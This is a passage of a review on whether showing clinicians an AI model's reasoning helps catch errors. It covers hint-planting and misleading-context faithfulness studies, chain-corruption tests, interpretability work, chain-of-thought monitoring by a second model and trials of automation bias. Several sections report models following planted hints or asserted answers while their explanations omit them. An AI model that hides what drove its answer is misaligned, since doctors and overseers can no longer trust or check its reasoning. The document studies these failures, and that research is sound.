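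For the expert evaluation, the team interviewed six people who had not helped with the design: two associate professors, two PhD students, a computer science student and an undergraduate. All worked on AI, most of them on medical AI. Each had 20 minutes to complete five tasks with VeriLLMed. All six said it suited the way they look for errors in a model's reasoning, and they most often mentioned the view that contrasts recurring errors with their reference paths. They asked for a larger knowledge graph, hints for new users and links to outside references. These are opinions after a short session, and the team did not measure whether participants found more errors, or found them faster, with VeriLLMed than they would have by reading the model's answers.

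### Why most of VeriLLMed's checks cannot run at the bedside

Branch and missing errors both depend on y*, the correct diagnosis. An exam question comes with an answer key, but a doctor consulting a model about a live patient does not yet know the diagnosis. Without y*, the software also could not build the reference path, which ends at y*. If it used the model's own answer instead, it would test only whether the steps support that answer, and a consistent but wrong chain would pass.

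Relation errors are the only kind that VeriLLMed could identify during care, because finding them requires only the model's path and the graph. Checking for them would not catch the error in the warfarin case. "No anticoagulants" is false because of what this patient takes, and iBKH contains only general medical knowledge. VeriLLMed is better suited to its intended use, helping developers find recurring weaknesses before a hospital adopts the model.

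### Summarising the reasoning while it runs

VeriLLMed analyses finished answers, whereas Woldesenbet and Behrens (2026), in *EXAIM*, propose to show clinicians the reasoning while the models are still writing. EXAIM, which their abstract also calls EXAID, is middleware (software that sits between other programs). It would receive the tokens from several AI agents and turn them into short, regularly updated summaries, because reading everything the agents write would take far too long. An agent here is a language model with an assigned role and sometimes its own tools. For example, Vivaldi, an emergency-department system described in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026), has agents for triage, diagnosis, critique and calculation, and another that writes the final explanation.

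The abstract comes from a university research symposium. It describes the problem and the design's aim but reports no results, so EXAIM is best treated as a proposal.

A live summary is harder to write than a summary of a finished chain, because the software has to select what to leave out before the reasoning is complete. An entry such as "no anticoagulants" may be routine until the model recommends a biopsy, when it becomes critical. The model may also withdraw a step after the clinician has read it in a summary.

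Even summaries of complete material leave things out. *Demo: Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO)* describes a Microsoft system that prepares patient histories for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide on cancer treatment. The system captured 94% of the most important information, and its recall was 0.84 under stricter criteria. Summaries of reasoning chains could leave out more or less than this, because reasoning chains are a different kind of text.

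### The stroke study's drawings

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes a system closer to clinical use. Its first agent summarises the stroke case. The second reasons through four steps that neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians derived from guidelines. The third restricts the answer to four options: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or a finding that the patient has not had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery).

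The team drew the step-by-step reasoning for representative successes and failures. In one failed case, the model identified the relevant details but then added a hallucination that led to the wrong recommendation.

The system had lower hallucination and omission rates than single models because of its multi-agent design, not the drawings, which the team made from selected cases to illustrate how the system succeeds or fails. The researchers compared versions of the system that varied the summary, the reasoning steps and the answer format, but none of these comparisons tested the effect of showing someone a drawing. For treatment recommendations, the four-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over a direct answer, the fixed options raised it by 3.8 points over free text, and the summary added only 0.6 points.

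The design could still make a display more practical, because a doctor can read four steps in an emergency, whereas the traces in ReasonDiag's test averaged 156 sentences. But the later agents reason from the first agent's summary, so if that summary omitted the warfarin, a display of the four steps would begin after the mistake.

### What each format hides

| Format | What it shows | What it hides | The patient on warfarin |
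|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every captured step, in order | Which steps matter and how they depend on each other | "No anticoagulants" is visible but may be one sentence among a hundred |
| Summary | The main line of reasoning | Steps that the summary leaves out | "Medications reviewed" may replace the false statement |
| Graph | Which steps support which conclusions | Exact wording, such as "probably", and any links the software missed | The biopsy advice leads back to "no anticoagulants", but warfarin appears only if the graph includes the record |
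| Evidence highlighting | Passages in the record that the software connects with the advice | The steps from evidence to advice, and the importance of unmarked passages | The fever may be highlighted while the warfarin entry is not |

*MedDecXtract XAI* gives an example of evidence highlighting. One model marks the medical decisions in a clinical note and sorts them into ten categories. A small language model then retrieves sentences from the same note that support each decision. This saves the reader from searching a long note, but because a second model picks the supporting sentences, they may not be what led to the decision. The developers are still looking for partners to test whether the highlights are useful and faithful in practice.

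In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several formats in an experiment with 125 undergraduates. Each student reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems in one format, decided whether each was right, and named the faulty step if it was not.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly named |
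|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures, but their verdict scores did not differ significantly from each other. The graph had the shortest average time, 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for plain text, but this difference was not significant.

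The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. Whether students could name the faulty step is better evidence, because they could not do that by always giving the same verdict.

The improvement also cannot be attributed to the graph itself, because the interactive formats had features that the plain text lacked, including colour-coded numbers and a panel that kept the problem and its key figures in view. Interactive text without a graph raised the rate for naming the faulty step by 13 points. In clinical use, a similar panel could show the patient's medication list beside the chain, which might help more with the warfarin error than a better graph. The solutions in the experiment had four to seven steps, far fewer than most medical traces,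 and only trials with clinicians can establish whether they would benefit too.

A reader who finds a faulty step also needs a way to act on it. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, argues that clinicians should be able to question individual steps and test what would happen under different assumptions. Hippo, a research prototype described in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), turns the chain into a tree that the user can edit before the model produces its final answer. A doctor could change "no anticoagulants" to "takes warfarin" and let the model continue. Participants in the study valued being able to see the chain and influence the response. However, the edit helps the patient only if the model's new answer depends on the corrected step.

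## Whether the displayed reasoning is what produced the answer

A reasoning chain is faithful if the answer depends on its steps. This is separate from medical correctness, which requires that the chain's facts are true and its conclusions follow from them. A doctor can judge correctness from the patient's record and medical knowledge, but judging faithfulness takes experiments on the model. The review *Critique of impure reason* found surprisingly few studies of how medical models reach their answers, as opposed to how often those answers are right.

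### Four combinations

Suppose the prompt for the patient on warfarin also includes a referral letter with the other hospital's opinion on the biopsy. The model might work from the drug list, or it might just follow that opinion.

| | Faithful chain | Unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | The chain notes the warfarin and concludes that the biopsy has to wait. The model advises waiting for that reason. | The chain is the same, but the model advises waiting because the letter recommended it. |
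| Medically wrong | The chain contains "no anticoagulants", and this false step leads the model to advise a biopsy. | The chain contains "no anticoagulants", but the model advises a biopsy because the letter recommended one. |

A doctor can check the displayed reasoning against the medication list to see whether it is correct, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it produced the answer, because the text would be the same either way. A correct but unfaithful chain does no harm to the current patient, but it could mislead the doctor about the next one by suggesting that the model takes anticoagulants into account when it only repeats what referral letters recommend.

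*Medical reasoning in LLMs* shows that a specialist can find some clinical mistakes by reading a model's reasoning chain. DeepSeek R1 answered 93 of 100 exam questions correctly, and a clinician examined the chains for the seven wrong answers. In one, a patient had suddenly lost the blood supply to a limb. The chain identified the problem and its urgency but went straight to surgery, skipping the heparin (a fast-acting anticoagulant) that should have come first. In another, the chain treated a five-week-old baby's age as a stronger reason against drug treatment than it was, and so favoured an operation too early.

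But no one could tell from reading the reasoning whether either mistake caused the wrong answer. The study also found that longer chains were more often wrong, and suggests that the extra length may signal uncertainty or an attempt to justify a wrong conclusion. The long chain could be faithful in the first case but not in the second.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question. Researchers first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option. If the answer moves to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain mentions it. The rate at which chains admit the hint is:

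admission rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option, with a chain that mentions the hint) ÷ (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

With b for the answer without the hint, a for the answer with it, h for the hinted option, and f = 1 if the chain mentions the hint, this is:

P(f = 1 | a = h and b ≠ h)

*MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, plots how often a model mentions a hint it has followed, but its printed formula divides by all questions, not just those where the model followed the hint. This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model follows 10 of 100 wrong hints and mentions all 10, while another follows 80 and mentions 20. Their admission rates are 100% and 25%, but the printed formula would score them 10% and 20%.

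Even the conditional rate needs care, because models often give different answers to the same question, and a few answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance. In those cases the hint did not produce the answer, so a chain that does not mention it has not left out a cause.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested reasoning models outside medicine. Ji and colleagues built on that paper, and Linzmayer and Elhadad cite it in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) for the finding that disclosure rates often remain below 20%.

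Ji and colleagues tested models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of hint, such as a user's suggestion, a highlighted option or a reference to the model's own earlier response. Admission rates reached 84% for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B but were only about 20–30% for GPT-4o, which had the highest accuracy without hints. The average rate was below 10% for hints built into the structure of the prompt and for those that referred to an earlier response. However, references to an earlier response rarely changed an answer, so their rate is based on relatively few cases. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, and people checked only some of its judgements.

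*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B."

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Explanations that mention the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
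| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude was more open about the hint, but it chose the wrong option in about 80% of cases whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, none of its 100 explanations mentioned it.

The test was harsh. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss a hint. A program searched those sentences for set phrases and could have missed a subtle mention. The results apply to short explanations given on request, not to raw traces. A user who supplies the correct answer may also seem to be giving an instruction, so following it is less surprising than following a doubtful line in a patient's record.

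### A false finding or a bare assertion

Linzmayer and Elhadad's test was closer to how errors enter a medical record, where staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option. In the other, it only asserted that this option was correct.

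The researchers tested three models. They could read the reasoning traces of two open models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 (R1-14B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only the final responses of the third, GPT-5.4. The last two columns below come from a subset of 1,153 questions and give the share of responses that did not mention the misleading sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omits the false evidence | Response omits the assertion |
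|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the invented evidence and appeared in fewer responses. An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points for the same kind of assertion attributed to a patient. A wrong diagnosis in a consultant's letter may therefore be more dangerous than one the patient reports.

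The raw traces were much more informative than the responses. Across the two open models, only 2–19% of traces omitted the misleading sentence. These figures include cases in which the model mentioned the sentence and rejected it, or ignored it altogether, so they are not admission rates. When a response omitted the assertion, the model had usually followed it (61–88% of cases, depending on the model), compared with only 2–15% of cases when a response omitted the false evidence. A doctor who sees no mention of an outside influence therefore cannot know whether the model followed one.

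GPT-4.1 classified each text by whether it mentioned the misleading sentence, and its labels closely matched a human reader's on a sample of 100 questions. But the questions were exam items with one misleading sentence planted in a fixed place, so they were much tidier than a real clinical record.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Another test changes the chain but not the question. For the patient on warfarin, researchers would remove the final answer from the model's chain, replace "no anticoagulants" with "takes warfarin", and have the model continue from there. If it recommended the biopsy with either wording, the statement about anticoagulants did not decide the answer.

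In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used software to alter the reasoning chains that 14 models wrote for medical exam questions. The software cut chains short, deleted or reordered steps, and replaced decisive words. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was no more than 1.6 points. Nine of the open models also answered without writing a chain, and their accuracy was higher by a median of 0.4 points.

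Xu and colleagues call such chains "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the final answer. This is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful, which would also require that they misdescribe what did cause the answer.

The evidence does not fully support even the weaker charge. The question stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model with a damaged chain could solve the problem again from the beginning, even if the original chain had guided its first answer. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Most of the models were small by current standards, and exam questions may need less written reasoning than a complicated treatment decision.

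Linzmayer and Elhadad avoided the first problem by removing the misleading sentence from the prompt and keeping the reasoning chain. They selected 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace at intervals of four sentences, attached the part before the cut to the original question, and had the model complete the answer 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong option therefore had to come from the partial chain.

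In the typical trace, the wrong option reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through when the original prompt contained false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it contained a bare assertion. The chains carried the error into the answer, but a reader would not have learned from them where the error came from. The later rise after a bare assertion may only reflect that the model usually settles on an answer near the end, because the experiment had no ordinary traces for comparison. The sample was also limited to one small model and to questions on which the misleading sentence had a clear effect.

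### Changing a detail about the patient

A faithful chain should also change when the facts change. If a chain includes warfarin as a reason for caution, and researchers delete warfarin from the record and ask again, the new chain should not mention it. Whether the advice changes depends on the rest of the case.

Xu and colleagues tested this by rewriting exam questions. For example, they changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "acute" and "chronic", or altered the patient's age or sex. The table gives averages for the 11 open models. Two of its figures, 7.6% and 16.6%, are calculated by subtraction from those Xu and colleagues report.

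| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became one about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the rewritten questions and almost never found that the edit had clearly changed the correct answer. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the 72.9% is not an error rate. A model could also have taken the new detail into account, decided that it made no difference, and left it out of the chain. The result is still a problem for displaying reasoning, because a doctor cannot tell from such a chain whether the model took the detail into account or missed it.

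The 16.6% is more worrying because in those cases the answer changed but the chain did not mention the altered detail. The clinicians also assessed 75 changed answers and agreed that 13.3% were harmful. One of these involved an apparent case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which changing the patient's age or sex made the answer non-urgent.

Afolabi and colleagues tested the details that the models cited. Each step of an explanation had to quote a phrase from the question. The researchers blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again, and only 10–12% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it appears, because medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the paper's example, a baby has recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. With "recurrent bacterial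 infections" blacked out, the next sentence still mentions repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections.

The paper also concludes that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but its numbers do not support this. For ChatGPT-5, it compares a 31% chance of correcting a wrong answer with a 5% chance of making a right one wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so removing steps gained about 2.5 points of accuracy and lost about 4.6. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models.

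### Looking inside the model

All these tests infer what happened inside the model from its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then graphed which features influenced which others in producing a particular output, and checked the graphs by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

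In one simple prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, though the prompt did not name Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to Sacramento.

The researchers applied the same method to a prompt about what other symptom to check for in a pregnant woman. The model's most likely response was a problem with vision, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Pre-eclampsia was not mentioned in the prompt, but the features for it were active and contributed to both responses. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely response became a question about poor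 appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

So a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the text can determine what the model recommends. Tracing of this kind could in principle test faithfulness directly, by comparing the written reasons with the features that influenced the answer, but it is far from practical for a hospital. Researchers have to build the imitation network, label its features and interpret the graph by hand. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers also need access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model does not have.

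*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* gives a less detailed picture, mapping roughly where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama3.3-70B, most of this processing takes place in the first half of the network. Such a map cannot show why the model recommended a biopsy for a particular patient. Both are laboratory studies, and neither reports using its methods in patient care. Probes, which are small classifiers that read internal activations, need much less computation, but they predict a property such as falsehood and do not reconstruct the reasoning.

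### What a vendor's summary cannot show

Most hospitals that use a leading commercial model will not see its raw trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad estimated how much this hinders detection by having a second model, gpt-4.1-mini, look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. It read either the trace or the visible response, and they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases. It caught 46% of the influenced answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, but no more than 18% when it read the visible responses of any of the three models.

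A description of typical warning signs raised the figure for the traces to 78% and the best figure for any response to 32%. The researchers wrote that description from the same data, so the higher figures may not hold for new cases. Access to a trace did not help with every model. Without the description, gpt-4.1-mini caught 18% from R1-14B's traces, the same as from its responses.

A vendor's summary falls somewhere between the trace and the response in how much it reveals, but none of these experiments measured where. It leaves out some of what the trace contains, and the trace is already incomplete. If 94% of traces mentioned a misleading note and the summariser kept half of those mentions, 47% of the summaries would include it. The doctor would have no way to tell that the other 53% had left it out.

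Newer models may not make this easier. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview reports a substantial decrease in "chain-of-thought monitorability" for its flagship GPT-6 Astra. The term refers to how well an observer can detect problems from the chain.

### Why an unfaithful chain can still help

The doctor in the warfarin case can find the error even if the chain is unfaithful. The medication list disproves "no anticoagulants" whether that claim caused the biopsy advice or merely accompanied it. Xu and colleagues accept that a chain with no influence on the answer can still help a reader check that answer. Their mountain-sickness example supports this, because a reader who compared the chain with the question would notice that the chain was about the acute form and the question was about the chronic one.

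This defence works only for errors that appear in the chain. A false statement there gives the doctor a reason to distrust the advice, whether or not it helped produce the answer. Finding no false statement is much weaker evidence that the advice is safe, because the real reason for the advice may be missing from the chain. In the test with wrong hints, a doctor could have read all of ChatGPT-5's explanations without learning that there was a hint.

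Faithfulness also affects what the doctor should do after finding an error. If the displayed chain did not produce the answer, the model might still recommend an urgent biopsy after the doctor corrects "no anticoagulants", because the recommendation was based on something the chain omits, such as the referral letter. Xu and colleagues therefore want independent checks tied to the question itself. For this patient, that means comparing the biopsy recommendation directly with the medication list, even after the doctor has corrected the chain.

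## Whether seeing the reasoning helps clinicians catch errors

A reasoning display makes care safer if doctors who see the steps reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Testing this means comparing doctors who see the steps with doctors who see only the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared formats using students and school maths problems. The closest equivalent with doctors is a randomised experiment in radiology.

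### An experiment with 101 radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States each assessed the same 20 cases. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles for doctors. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. They took part online in late 2025, with no upper time limit.

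The team randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images, in one of three formats. The short answer gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential list gave five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a brief reason for each. The step-by-step version explained how the findings led to one diagnosis.

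| Format | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential list | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

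Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the list group by 9.7 points and the short-answer group by 7.2. The confidence interval for its lead over the short-answer group runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

The steps were an explanation that GPT-4 wrote on request, not a raw trace of its reasoning. In the paper's example, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis first and the supporting findings afterwards, so the written steps could not have shaped the diagnosis. They could still help a reader check it, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that they helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

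### Better checking or better advice?

The step-by-step prompt changed GPT-4's advice as well as its explanation. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with this prompt and 15 when it gave the short answer. Knowing how often the radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was right and when it was wrong helps separate the two effects.

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
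|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4% of assessments and the short answer in 30.6%. By this measure, the steps did not help them catch errors. The comparison is rough because the step-by-step figure comes from only four cases and GPT-4 did not fail on exactly the same cases in each format.

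The same table gives an idea of where the 7.2 points came from. A group's accuracy is approximately:

accuracy = m · c + (1 − m) · (1 − w) · r

Here m is the share of cases the model gets right, c is how often radiologists follow a right diagnosis, w is how often they follow a wrong one, and r is how often a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis comes up with the right one. The first term covers correct answers from following a right diagnosis, and the second covers those from correcting a wrong one.

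For the step-by-step group, c is between 90.8% and 94.0%, so the first term is between 72.6% and 75.2%. For the short-answer group, c is between 81.2% and 90.1%, so the first term is between 60.9% and 67.6%. The first term is therefore at least five points higher in the step-by-step group, so better correction of wrong advice can account for at most about two of the 7.2 points.

Some of those five points come from the one extra case GPT-4 got right, which alone could account for up to 4.5 of them. The rest come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more readily. Both help patients, but neither would protect the patient on warfarin, whose doctor has to reject the model's advice.

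Spitzer and colleagues ran two analyses to account for differences in the quality of the advice. The first used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the short-answer group's odds of a correct diagnosis. The second included only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The steps had no significant effect on those cases, where accuracy was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI.

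Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second analysis leaves out cases in which the advice made more of a difference. Judging by its percentages, it seems to include only eight of the 20 cases, and scores were already near 95%, so the steps could not have raised them much. The second analysis therefore does not rule out a benefit from the steps. But the first analysis measures overall accuracy, which can rise even if clinicians get no better at catching errors.

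Adjusting further for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers reduced the step-by-step group's advantage over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6. Its advantage over the short answer fell to 2.5 points, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference. This adjustment may be too severe. Steps make the advice longer and take time to read, so adjusting for length and time may also remove part of their effect.

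### Faulty steps and long lists

Displaying the reasoning in the warfarin case would help only if the doctor noticed the one false line. The radiologists do not seem to have reacted much to false lines. With the step-by-step format, they followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). The percentages are consistent with eight cases in each group, which would mean half of GPT-4's correct diagnoses came with a faulty explanation.

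Perhaps the radiologists recognised the diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the text, which would be sensible because the image is the main evidence in radiology. A doctor reading treatment advice can't answer the question from an image, and might read the steps more carefully or rely on them more.

The experiment also had no step-by-step case that paired a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation. Several cases did resemble the "rational hallucination" that worried the spine surgeons, in which an orderly argument ends in a wrong conclusion. The radiologists rejected about 70% of these, but they rejected the short wrong answers just as often.

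Of the formats, the differential list did the most harm when it was wrong. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis in 63.3% of cases where only the diagnosis was wrong and 80.0% where the explanation was wrong too. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with tumours in her liver and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that begins inside the eye, but GPT-4's list of five diagnoses did not include it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others. The list was also the longest format, so radiologists were not more cautious when given more explanation.

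GPT-4 alone scored 80%, higher than every group of radiologists. In the step-by-step group, the average radiologist rejected about 2.8 of the four wrong diagnoses, but also lost between 1.0 and 1.5 cases by rejecting diagnoses that were right. Since the group scored below GPT-4, its average radiologist must have replaced fewer than 1.5 of the wrong diagnoses with the right one. In a hospital, rejecting a wrong diagnosis can be valuable even if the doctor has no better idea yet, since the next step may be another test or a call to a colleague, but an experiment that scores a single typed diagnosis doesn't measure this benefit.

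### How much wrong advice gets through

Research on automation bias began in aviation, long before language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the bias in 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

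The bias also affects treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of heart tracings that software wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, who tested whether training protects doctors against a language model's errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations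 for three of the cases contained deliberate errors, while the other half received recommendations without errors.

Three reviewers, who did not know each physician's group, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the team designed the scoring to detect when physicians accepted false information uncritically.

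| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, reasoning scores there fell by roughly twice as much, or between 23 and 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

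The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice. It also did not vary whether physicians saw the AI's reasoning. But its results set a demanding standard for any display of reasoning, because the physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, even though they had more training than most in judging AI output and chose whether to look at the advice.

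Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring, though it measures whether doctors copy a chatbot's text, not whether they catch its errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of doctors who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's text into their notes. However, a doctor can adopt a wrong idea without copying its wording, and the researchers did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

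*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence in this field comes from written cases that do not change while the doctor works. With a real patient, a doctor can ask another question or repeat an examination, which may expose an error that would stay hidden in a written case. But the doctor may also have far less than the 12 minutes per case that Qazi's physicians had.

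### A warning light in place of an explanation

The Lahore team then tried to reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked on six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

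One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two "nudges", small cues meant to change behaviour without restricting anyone's choice. Before starting, these physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, so that they would not expect it to be always right. With each recommendation, they also saw an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red traffic light, which reflected the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

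The group with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain from something a doctor can take in at a glance, though the true effect could be very small.

The traffic light is closer to interception than to a reasoning display. The three models are the detector, and the light is a gate that only warns, so the physician can still follow bad advice. Its value depends on whether the models recognise the errors. If they made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light on wrong advice could strengthen automation bias.

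The same group received both nudges, so the gain could come from the accuracy reminder, the light or the two together. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, and part of it may come from physicians accepting correct advice with more confidence. A trial could compare the two safeguards directly by giving one group the light and another the model's reasoning.

### Doctors working with a reasoning model

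*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports another study of DeepSeek R1, with junior anaesthetists. At a hospital in Guangzhou, 32 juniors each wrote plans for 20 simulated cases. Half worked alone. The other half wrote their own plan first, then entered the case on R1's public website and could revise their plan after reading its reasoning and recommendations. Sixteen senior anaesthetists provided a benchmark.

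The juniors with R1 scored 86.0 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 61.7 for those working alone and 91.7 for the seniors. The three groups' safety scores, in the same order, were 90.3, 70.7 and 94.3. The team had planted errors in five of the 20 AI responses, including micrograms written as milligrams, which makes a dose a thousand times too high, and advice that ignored a severely narrowed heart valve. The juniors adopted 65% of R1's suggestions overall, and the team warns of a high risk of automation bias in critical situations.

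This is a large improvement, but the study cannot attribute it to the visible reasoning, because every junior who used R1 saw both its reasoning and its advice. Separating the two effects would have required a third group that saw only the recommendations. The researchers also wrote the planted errors into R1's responses themselves, so these errors may not resemble the ones R1 makes when its own reasoning goes wrong.

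The recorded times suggest that the juniors did not read much of R1's responses. Those with R1 took 33.3 minutes for all 20 cases, while those working alone took 33.8. The R1 group therefore spent about 100 seconds per case writing a plan, consulting the model, reading its response and revising the plan.

### How long the reading takes

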